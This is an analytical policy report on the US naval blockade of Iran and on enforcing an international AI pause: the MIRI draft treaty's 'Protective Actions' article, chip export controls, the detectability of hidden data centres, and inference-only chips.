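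The blockade's record in reopening the Strait of Hormuz is mixed. In April it undid a reopening that Iran had already announced. In June Iran agreed to reopen the strait and the United States agreed to lift the blockade, so the blockade probably served as a bargaining chip. But the agreement also promised Iran an end to the war, and nobody outside the talks can say how much each of these offers contributed to Iran's decision.

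The US military has since restored much of the traffic by protecting ships. CENTCOM says more than 4,000 commercial vessels have passed through the strait under its protection in recent months, carrying two billion barrels of crude from Gulf allies. The consultancy Rystad Energy estimated that in October the region's oil exports returned to about their pre-war level of 15 to 16 million barrels a day, then fell to about 13 million in early November. Iranian attacks on tankers contributed to the fall, as did attacks on a Saudi pipeline that bypasses the strait. Iran has not accepted free navigation. On 27 November an adviser to the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said the strait would stay shut and Iran would not let the blockade remain.

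### Violence

The three Indian sailors are the only people whose deaths officials have publicly tied to American enforcement of the blockade. Far more people have died in the rest of the war, and at least 24 seafarers have died in the wider crisis around the strait. The drone attack and the two ship seizures in April were direct responses to the blockade. How far the blockade contributed to the exchange of fire on 7 May is less clear, because the US Navy was also running an operation in the strait at the time. The fighting of 8 July began while the blockade was suspended, so the blockade was not its immediate cause.

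Trump has preferred the blockade to heavy air strikes in recent months, according to Gramer. The blockade may therefore have replaced worse violence, at least for a time. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was pressing the United States to restart the war or let Israel bomb Iran's nuclear and missile sites. The Gulf states, Pakistan and Turkey lobbied Washington against it.

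The danger has grown as the blockade has taken effect. On 22 November Trump threatened to sink Iranian vessels that tested the blockade, and Iran's foreign ministry replied the next day that it would use "all available means" (DeCamp 2026, *Iran Says It Will Use 'All Available Means'*). There were rumours that Iran would send out loaded tankers and threaten to strike regional infrastructure if the Americans interfered. On 26 November an American aircraft disabled the Palau-registered Pacific Archer as it left Iran. The next day the head of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force promised action "in the air and at sea" (Daily Sabah, *Iran's Guards warn enemies of action in air and at sea*).

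Iran's navy chief, Rear Admiral Shahram Irani, said on 30 November that his forces would soon carry out plans to break the blockade, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran will ‘soon’ execute plans to break US naval blockade* (2026). On 1 December a senior official in the Guards' navy said Iran could hit American military and civilian interests across the region, directly or indirectly. He did not say what actions Iran was considering, according to Cyprus Mail's *Iran will soon carry out plans to counter US blockade, Guards say* (2026). Hawkins said of the Iranian threats, "I like to see them try."

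Governments often make such threats without carrying them out, and Iran's navy is much weaker than it was in February. But Iran can still damage a few tankers or a Gulf oil terminal and wait for insurers and importing countries to react. It also has less reason to delay an attack as its income disappears. Japan faced similar time pressure in 1941, though its shortage was of fuel rather than money.

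On 3 December an American aircraft destroyed an Iranian sea drone that was trying to lay mines in the strait, the second in five days, according to CENTCOM (*US destroys Iranian sea drone attempting to lay mines in Strait*, The Times of Israel, 2026). As of 4 December Iran had not launched the operation it had promised.

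## What draft AI agreements say about forcing compliance

When the United States blockaded Iran, it did not state in its notices what Iran had to do to end the blockade. Governments negotiating an AI pause could settle that kind of question before anyone breaks the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest attempt to do so, the MIRI draft, with a commentary on each article. One article permits sabotage, seizure and military strikes. In a 16-page version published in the proceedings of an AI safety conference in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

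### A coalition run by two governments

The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, which would rule out another model like China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must open its training code and data to review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspectors can refuse. If France joined, a French university would need approval from both countries' inspectors to train a model in this range.

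Governments have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find every cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, move it to a monitored facility and submit a register of the locations. Scher and colleagues argue that gathering the chips in a few places makes them easier for inspectors to watch and easier for other states to disable if the host government starts a forbidden run. Each government that signs therefore gives its rivals a list of targets, which is a lot to ask if it doesn't trust them.

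An Executive Council governs the coalition. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can admit others. It decides only by consensus, and each member can also veto decisions by the technical body that manages the thresholds and inspections.

A party that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The other party must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can order a "challenge inspection", and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". The draft uses that term for sabotage, seizure or military action against a forbidden AI project.

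Because of the consensus rule, the Council cannot inspect an American or Chinese site, or find either country in violation, unless that country agrees. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries use their own intelligence services to verify compliance and by giving them everything the technical body learns. They would probably know about each other's violations, but no common body could rule on them.

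Scher and colleagues borrowed much of this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can recommend penalties and refer grave cases to the UN. The convention does not authorise members to bomb a violator. In 2021, members suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons.

### Article XII: when a state may act

Article XII, on Protective Actions, has nine paragraphs. The first justifies these actions on the grounds that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every party, that Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence, and that the speed of the threat may require states to act pre-emptively.

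The second paragraph lets a party act if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is breaking, or "imminently intends" to break, the agreement's limits in order to develop or deploy superintelligence. The action must be necessary and proportionate.

Under an earlier article, unauthorised development above the limits automatically counts as an attempt to create superintelligence. A government that secretly repeated the DeepSeek-V3 run to build a better translation program would meet this definition. The acting state therefore needs evidence of the run's size rather than its purpose.

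The drafters chose this rule because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They set the limit at 10^24 FLOP because they expect models of that size to be safe with current algorithms. This leaves a margin for error, but it also means a government can cross the limit and become open to attack well before it has built anything dangerous.

The limit can also fall at short notice. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can lower the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs the Council's approval. A run that was legal one day could therefore be grounds for a Protective Action the next. Such changes may be justified. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting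 that the factor may be as high as sixty for developers catching up with existing models. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 2 × 10^22 a year later, just above the level where monitoring begins.

Protective Actions are a last resort. A state should first try sanctions or trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council, or similar measures. It may skip these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", so the list's value depends on how broadly governments interpret that exception.

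A government with 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days, before its five days to explain itself were over. If crossing the limit counts as an emergency, almost every violation is one, and other governments don't have to try sanctions first. But the same chips would need about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP and almost eight years to reach 10^27, so other governments would often have time for milder measures. The article would be safer if the exception depended on how soon the run could become dangerous.

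### Article XII: what a state may do

The third paragraph lists cyber operations to sabotage AI development, interdiction or seizure of chip clusters, military action to disable or destroy hardware, and the physical disabling of particular facilities. The list is open-ended but does not mention a blockade, which would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to tailor an action to AI development.

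Parties must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict would still apply, and it is stricter. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, whatever the mission requires. Another article asks governments to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, so that a strike would be less likely to also shut down, for example, a hospital's records.

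A party may not use a Protective Action to take territory, change a government, extract resources or pursue broader military aims. The text bans annexation and permanent occupation but does not expressly ban temporary occupation, which a state might want if it had to search a large site for hidden chips.

The acting state must publish a statement when it begins to act, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the action's protective purpose, identify the targeted activities and assets, and commit the state to stop once the target meets stated conditions. This requirement fits sabotage badly, because a state that has planted a virus in a rival's data centre will not want to announce it, and security might never permit the announcement.

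The action must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the equipment, or the acting state decides that the threat has abated. But if the United States were acting against China, it could apparently veto the certification. China would then have to show that it had surrendered or destroyed the equipment, or wait for the United States to decide that the threat had abated.

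In the eighth paragraph, parties promise not to regard "measured" Protective Actions as provocative and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that actions meeting the article's requirements are neither aggression nor a justification for force. The promise does not seem to cover ordinary sanctions, because the second paragraph treats them as a step before Protective Actions. On a literal reading, a party may therefore retaliate against a trade ban but not against a missile strike. The drafters probably did not intend this result, since the commentary counts sanctions as Protective Actions.

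Finally, the Executive Council reviews each action after it takes place, when the data centre may already have been destroyed. If the Council finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same penalties as for other violations.

### The version on the book's website

Another version of the draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a ban on superintelligence. Article XII is almost identical in the two versions, but the institutions around it are very different.

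The website's treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference in which every party has one vote. The agency's Executive Council has fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and the other ten members are elected to two-year terms. A majority can order a challenge inspection, find a violation or condemn a Protective Action, and no member has a veto. The Council must report its reviews of Protective Actions to the conference.

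With all fifteen members voting, eight governments could therefore send inspectors into an American data centre over American objections. In the paper's version, the United States could prevent this. Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council reflects where power over AI lies and can adapt more quickly because fewer governments have to agree. The change probably makes the agreement easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it also removes the only body in either version that could rule against them.

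The amendment procedure also changed. Any single party can block an amendment to the website's treaty by rejecting it, whereas amendments in the paper's version take effect once the Executive Council agrees. The United States and China could therefore widen Article XII without the consent of the countries exposed to it.

The paper's wording is also less formal. On the website, a party "shall not" develop superintelligence, while in the paper it "does not". Negotiators generally use "shall" for binding duties and avoid it in political declarations, although a court would consider the whole text when deciding whether the parties meant to be bound.

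Both versions are unfinished legal texts. The website's drafters admit they are "not well-versed in international law". In a separate copy of the enforcement article, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, one clause uses a different acronym for the agency than the other clauses do, presumably left over from an earlier draft.

### Leaving the agreement

Under the website's treaty, a party may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, a condition borrowed from older arms-control treaties. During the twelve-month notice period, it must move every large chip cluster and all its advanced chip-making equipment out of its territory to places the agency approves, or make them permanently unusable. Article XII still applies to the state after it withdraws.

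If a departing government keeps the chips while it is still a member, other parties could treat this as a violation and take Protective Actions before the year ends.

The drafters mention stronger safeguards that they left out. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's data centres. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that the chips stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Parties could also place important equipment in third countries, which could confiscate it. These measures would reduce the need for bombing, because a government that left the agreement would lose the use of its chips without an attack. They would also expose every member to a mistaken or malicious shutdown while the agreement was still in force.

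Under the Vienna Convention, withdrawal frees a state from its obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise, so a treaty could in principle forbid a state from having large clusters even after it withdraws. Whether other states would still have permission to use force is much more doubtful, since that permission would depend on consent that the government has plainly withdrawn.

The drafters cite as a precedent the UN sanctions imposed on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those sanctions did not involve force, and their authority came from the Security Council, not the treaty. The case supports going to the Council, but not a right of former treaty partners to strike on their own.

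### Self-defence or consent

Self-defence is probably the weakest legal basis for Article XII, because training a model is not an armed attack. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but that describes a capability, not a government's decision to use it. Lawyers often distinguish pre-emptive force, used against an attack that is about to happen, from preventive force, used against a danger that may develop later. The article uses "pre-emptive" for force that would usually be preventive. Its parties also cannot override the UN Charter by agreement.

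Abecassis, one of the drafters, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison is politically useful because it explains why rivals might cooperate without trusting each other, but it does not solve the legal problem. NATO's treaty, for example, commits members to help one another after an armed attack and cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which permits self-defense in that situation.

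The argument that a state consented in advance is stronger when both states are parties. But it may fail if a government objects at the last minute, and that government would have even more reason to object if the United States and China had since widened the article without its agreement.

The promise not to retaliate is also weak because it covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, and the two sides are likely to disagree about whether a given action met them. Suppose American missiles destroy a Chinese data centre, and China insists that the chips were forecasting the weather. If China is right, the strike was unnecessary and the promise does not apply. The Executive Council cannot decide who is right without the votes of both countries. China would therefore be free, on its own reading, to treat the strike as an armed attack.

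### States outside the agreement

Article XII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers non-parties as well as parties. It refers to non-parties acting "in violation of" the agreement, although a state cannot violate a treaty it never accepted. Article I goes further and reserves to parties the right to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. But the draft gives parties no general right to confiscate chips that non-parties already own.

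The promise of restraint binds only the parties, so a non-party whose data centre is bombed keeps its right of self-defence. Its allies may also be obliged to help it. A 1961 treaty, for example, commits China to help North Korea if another state attacks it. If China joined the agreement and the United States then struck a North Korean data centre, China would be committed to giving North Korea military assistance despite having promised the United States not to treat the strike as a justification for force.

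Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it might be unable to join an AI agreement because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

The drafters argue that the agreement has to cover everyone. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint US-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. They expect most other governments to join once they understand the danger, in return for security and access to permitted AI, with sanctions for those that remain reluctant. They consider a single superintelligence built by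 an outsider about as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

If that comparison is right, governments may well act whatever the law permits, but the comparison does not give them a legal right to do so. A UN Security Council resolution would give them that right against a small non-party, and a coalition led by the United States and China would start with two of the five permanent members on its side. The draft mentions the Council only as one of the options to try before a Protective Action. Normally requiring the Council's approval for force against non-parties would solve much of the legal problem, but it would cause some delay and give Britain, France and Russia a veto.

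### Who judges the evidence

The article does not name anyone to decide whether evidence is credible. The Executive Council may recommend a Protective Action, but a party does not have to wait for it to do so. In practice, the state that wants to act will judge its own evidence, much of which will come from its intelligence services. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on the basis of such intelligence, which proved wrong.

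Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They chose the short deadlines for explanations and inspections hoping that governments would wait for a ruling. Other agreements leave the threat of force implicit, but Scher and colleagues prefer to state it because they think a clear threat deters better and a written rule can include limits on the misuse of force. They think military action has to be available to deter a government that wrongly believes reckless development would benefit it.

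It is reasonable to write the rule down, because a state that has to name its targets and its conditions for stopping has less room for a pretext than one acting without a rule. But a government can also use the article's legal-sounding language to justify a strike it already wanted to carry out. The safeguard against this is the Council's review, which works only when the Council can reach a decision. The review is therefore more useful against a middle-sized power than against either of the two countries most able to carry out such strikes.

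The drafters cite precedents including Chapter VII of the UN Charter and the UN sanctions on Iran, both of which depend on the Security Council. Most of their other examples are operations by individual states: Stuxnet, the computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian centrifuges; the strikes on Iran in June 2025; and Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998. The drafters acknowledge that precedent can show that an approach is feasible without showing that it works. Precedent also cannot show that the approach is legal. Desert Fox followed Iraq's obstruction of UN inspectors, who left before the bombing and could not return until November 2002. A strike on one site would seriously damage an AI agreement if it ended inspections at all the others.

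### Proposals with weaker enforcement

Other proposals for limiting AI are much less specific about force. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty whose main rule is a global cap on the computation used to train a model. The draft calls for emergency response plans and whistleblower protection but leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in 2024 by Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, would require its members, including at least the United States and China, to stop unsafe training within their borders only once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would judge when that point had arrived. Barten expects members to check on one another and prevent such systems elsewhere because it would be in their interest. Governments would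 have to give up less at first than under an immediate halt. But they would have to agree that the danger point had arrived just when they had the most to lose by stopping, and a state that disputed the institutes' judgment could keep training.

*Building the Pause Button*, a 2025 report from the campaign group PauseAI, concentrates on the supply chain for AI chips. This approach enforces an agreement by denying access to chips, so it needs the cooperation of the countries where the suppliers are. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report that recommends a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but over perhaps a decade instead of a year. A government would violate a slowdown by moving too fast, which is harder to prove than a breach of a fixed ban and a less convincing reason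 for an attack.

| Proposal | Trigger | Measures | Who decides | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Credible evidence of forbidden AI development | Sanctions and similar steps first, except in emergencies; then sabotage, seizure or military action | The acting state, with later review by a US–China council that needs consensus | No access to large clusters; open to Protective Actions |
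| If Anyone Builds It | The same | The same | The acting state, with later review by a majority of a 15-member council | The same, including states that have withdrawn |
| Compute-cap treaty | Training above the cap | Emergency plans; enforcement left to a future agency | The future agency | Not bound by the cap |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | AI close to escaping human control | Members halt unsafe training at home | AI safety institutes | Members expected to prevent unsafe AI there |

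*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that warnings from the AI companies warrant urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The article's full title begins "September 12th's Red Alert", according to Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive*. Amodei published his call for slower progress on that date, four days before the article appeared.

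In 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that a cyber operation counts as a use of force if it causes the kind of physical damage that a bomb or missile would. This test bears directly on Article XII. Under it, software that erases a half-trained model might not be force, but software that disables the cooling and burns out the chips probably would be. A government that chose sabotage as the milder option could therefore still give the target a claim to self-defence.

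## What a cut-off of AI chips can and cannot stop

Unlike sabotage or a missile strike, refusing to sell chips to a rival normally gives it no claim to self-defence, and the United States and its allies control enough of the chip industry to make a refusal effective. A well-run cut-off could keep a country from building large new data centres for years. But it would not stop the country from using the chips it already has, and it would become less effective as developers learned to reach the same capability with fewer chips.

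### Where denial would bite

An AI chip starts as a design. A factory, or "fab", then uses light to print the circuits on silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, while older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make somewhat less advanced chips at greater cost. A packaging plant joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Data-centre owners install the finished chips in servers and often rent out access to them over the internet.

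Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe how few companies can do this work. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that most AI developers use.)

| Stage | Main suppliers in 2026 | Effect of a cut-off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, with 100% of the market | Prevents new fabs for the most advanced chips | Takes years to matter; DUV machines still work |
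| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC, with almost all advanced processors | Stops most new chips within months | Front companies; domestic fabs |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Limits how many AI chips a domestic fab can complete | Stockpiles; new domestic producers |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with most of the market | Denies the target the best chips | The target can employ its own designers |
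| Rented computing | Cloud companies in many countries | Ends access within minutes | The provider must know who the customer is |

The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China, so Chinese fabs make their best processors on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which is slower and wastes more. The United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, although Chinese companies had bought large stocks beforehand. Memory may now limit Chinese production as much as lithography does, because a fast processor is of little use in training if its memory can't supply data quickly enough.

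A fab can also be deceived about its customer. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) which ended up with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei was already under American sanctions, and TSMC thought it was supplying another company.

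Koopmanschap and Barten still expect governments to be able to control new chips. Inspectors would track each chip from the fab to a monitored data centre, and governments would refuse transfers to anywhere else and close any fab that nobody could monitor. As a last resort, governments could halt production altogether. This would ruin several large companies, but it is feasible because there are few fabs. A secret fab for advanced chips is implausible for now because the plant would be so large and complex. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature.

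### Why a naval blockade suits chips poorly

A blockade stops trade with buyers and sellers that the blockading state cannot control. The United States blockaded Iran partly because American sanctions had not stopped Chinese refineries from buying Iranian oil. The main suppliers of AI chips are in friendly countries, where customs officers can stop the chips before export if the governments cooperate. If one of those governments refuses, its exporters can send the chips by air.

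The 1.9 million barrels of oil on the tanker Tifani were worth about $170 million at $90 a barrel, enough to buy roughly 5,500 H100s at 2025 prices. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so servers holding that many chips would weigh about 90 tonnes, less than one Boeing 777 freighter can carry. About 16 flights could deliver 100,000 chips. An enforcer would have to close the country's airspace and be ready to shoot down civilian aircraft to prevent those flights.

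A blockade of the target's ports would cut off its oil, machinery and raw materials, greatly harming people who have nothing to do with AI. It would not remove the chips already installed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. Unlike Japan's oil in 1941, chips are not used up as they run, and they can work for years. A government that loses its supply therefore faces no fixed date when its data centres will stop. That removes one reason to attack early, though a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power may still fear falling behind.

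Lithography machines are much easier to deny than chips. An EUV machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint. ASML sold only 44 of them in 2024, so it should be able to account for each one. The machines also need expert upkeep, and their maker can disable them remotely, according to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*. Nvidia has no such control over an H100 after delivery.

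This control is less useful against China, which has many of ASML's DUV machines but none of its EUV machines. More than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024 came from China. Withdrawing spare parts and engineers would reduce output, but it is hard to predict how quickly, because Chinese engineers would repair what they could and take parts from idle machines. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus that China can also build DUV machines, though it still needs foreign components. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

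### What American controls on China have achieved

US rules on selling AI chips to China have seldom lasted two years. The United States first banned sales of the best chips in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slower versions that complied, and the government banned those a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these slower chips, called H800s. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of a still weaker chip, the H20, allowed them again within months, and in December agreed to sales of the much stronger H200.

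Legal chip sales to China were once substantial. Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion in the financial year ending in January 2025. Bessent's account of the few H200 orders suggests that sales have not recovered.

Smuggling has made up part of the difference. Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal against chip trafficking. At about $31,000 each, that would be 32,000 H100s, or fewer if the $1 billion included servers. The trade is so hard to observe that CNAS's 2025 estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

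On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of a California server business. An indictment alleges that more than $300 million of Nvidia servers went to China through other countries using false paperwork. In an earlier case, prosecutors filed charges in August 2025 over exports that allegedly began in October 2022. Investigators in such cases work backwards from shipping and payment records. They can punish a smuggler that way, but a delay of almost three years is far too long to prevent a training run.

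Export controls fall short partly because they govern a chip's sale and not where it goes afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose checking whether chips stay where their licence says, whether the buyer is genuine, and whether anyone is using the chips for something prohibited. They think governments could introduce these checks in about a year. The checks would work best on future exports. Barnett warns that chips smugglers have already moved may have no records.

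China's own production of AI chips is growing. An American export-control official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though some private estimates were several times higher. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. A 910C is rated for roughly four-fifths as many operations per second as an H100, so the planned output would equal about 470,000 H100s. Memory shortages may well have kept actual output below that.

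All this leaves China with about 5.5 per cent of the chips in Epoch AI's count. Fithian says the country has less computing hardware than OpenAI. Yet Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Nobody can observe how large the gap would be without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which is reasonable evidence that the controls were slowing DeepSeek down.

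A country can have a small gap in AI models despite a large gap in hardware because knowledge spreads. Chinese developers read foreign research, study released models and learn which methods are worth trying, and a chip ban prevents none of this. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind the leader gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from this spread of knowledge. That percentage comes from fitting the paper's model to assumed targets, not from measurement.

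The same model suggests that chip controls would be more valuable during a pause than in a race. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it catches up, and has to rely on its own research. In Gan's example, a follower denied chips takes 12 months to close the six-month gap, while one with as much computing power as the leader takes 4.4 months. Denying the follower chips therefore gives other governments more than seven extra months to respond.

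### Finding the hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that enforcement is likely to fail at the third task, and that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Supply controls and inspections at known sites can keep working below that size, so their conclusion does not mean that enforcement as a whole fails there.

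The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes mainly from electricity and cooling. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, so it needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, although the computers fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out in satellite pictures.

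A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled equipment like that on a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and looks from the outside like any other air-conditioned container. Small sites are also hard to pick out in electricity records. Researchers estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest of these.

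In one test of satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, they add, so the true threshold could be lower than 10,000.

It could also be higher, because the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government could put chips underground or in a factory that already uses a lot of power. With such concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to keep secret. Ownership records only loosely limit how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners,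 and further work could probably trace many of the rest, but something like a million might remain unaccounted for.

A reader of *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), an online summary of the paper, argues that many advocates of a pause would still permit inference (running existing models). Large data centres would therefore stay in use, and inspectors would have to work out what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

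A small site could also complete a large training run, given enough time. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in four to six months. A site with 10,000 of the same chips could do as much computation in about four years, well within the length of some proposed pauses. Several hidden sites could finish sooner if they could train one model together. Barnett suggests that internet providers might notice the data passing between the sites, but a competent government might disguise it.

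The MIRI draft's training limit is much easier to break in secret. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would exceed it in about a month, and satellites would probably not pick out the building that housed them. Enforcing such a low limit depends on finding nearly all the chips when the agreement begins and keeping new ones from disappearing afterwards.

### Chips that cannot train

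In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposes a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, describe it in a newspaper article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Chip factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make chips for inference instead. Some of these chips would be useless for training because an approved model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would be built permanently into their circuits.

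Governments would register existing chips and retire them as replacements arrived. People could keep using AI, so the pause would cost less than halting all chip production. Over time, the installed stock would shrink, which an export ban cannot achieve, so a country that later broke the agreement would have less hardware to train with.

The proposal also relies on frontier training runs being large. Eichengreen and colleagues argue that to go well beyond Astra, a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, while pretending to use them for something else. They admit that someone who trains a small model on a single computer may be impossible to catch.

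One objection is that the line between training and inference is becoming less clear. Developers now improve a model partly by having it attempt many problems, which is inference, then grading its answers and adjusting its weights. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that a laboratory's inference computing may therefore be part of a training programme. If inference-only chips could do that part of the work, a violator would need fewer of the older chips for the rest. Chips with fixed weights would make this less effective, because the model producing the answers could not improve as it went along, but its answers could still be used to train another model.

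Barnett is concerned that a model that could automate AI research might discover better algorithms through inference alone. Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, says that inference-only chips would prevent a model from training its successor. That is true of training on those chips, but someone with hidden training chips could use the model's discoveries to train with fewer chips.

The economics are uncertain too. AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, a Canadian company that builds a model's weights into its chips. Analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* doubt that many companies will want hardware tied to one model, because the chip becomes obsolete when the model does. Eichengreen and colleagues reply that a pause would slow the replacement of models and make such chips a better investment. That seems right, but permanent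 weights are also a drawback for safety. Taalas can change the model only in chips that have not left the factory, so if researchers found a dangerous flaw in an approved model, correcting it might require replacing the chips.

A fab that makes inference chips could also secretly make training chips, so inspectors would have to watch production closely. The ten-year plan assumes that both the United States and China want to pause. Fithian thinks outsiders could slow a great power that refused to pause, but he expects this to be much harder than reaching an agreement with it.

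### How long a cut-off keeps working

The yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability, which estimates cited by Barnett put at between threefold and sixtyfold, sets a time limit on a cut-off. If a forbidden run needs N chips today and the need falls by a factor of r each year, the time until it needs only M chips is

t = ln(N ÷ M) ÷ ln(r)

A forbidden training run is assumed here to need 100,000 H100-equivalents now, because that is of the same order as Fithian's estimate for Astra. If the number needed falls by a factor of three each year, it will take about 2.1 years (ln(10) ÷ ln(3)) to reach 10,000, the size at which hidden sites become hard to find. If it falls by a factor of six each year, it will take about 1.3 years.

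| Yearly fall in chips needed | Years to reach 10,000, starting from 100,000 | Starting from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The starting figure matters less than the yearly rate of fall. Doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000 adds only about eight months at a threefold yearly fall, while slowing the fall from threefold to 1.5-fold adds more than three and a half years. No estimate supports the 1.5-fold rate; the table includes it to illustrate what restrictions on research might achieve. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. They would be hard to enforce, although he notes that fairly few researchers can advance the frontier, and a secret programme that recruited many of them might attract attention.

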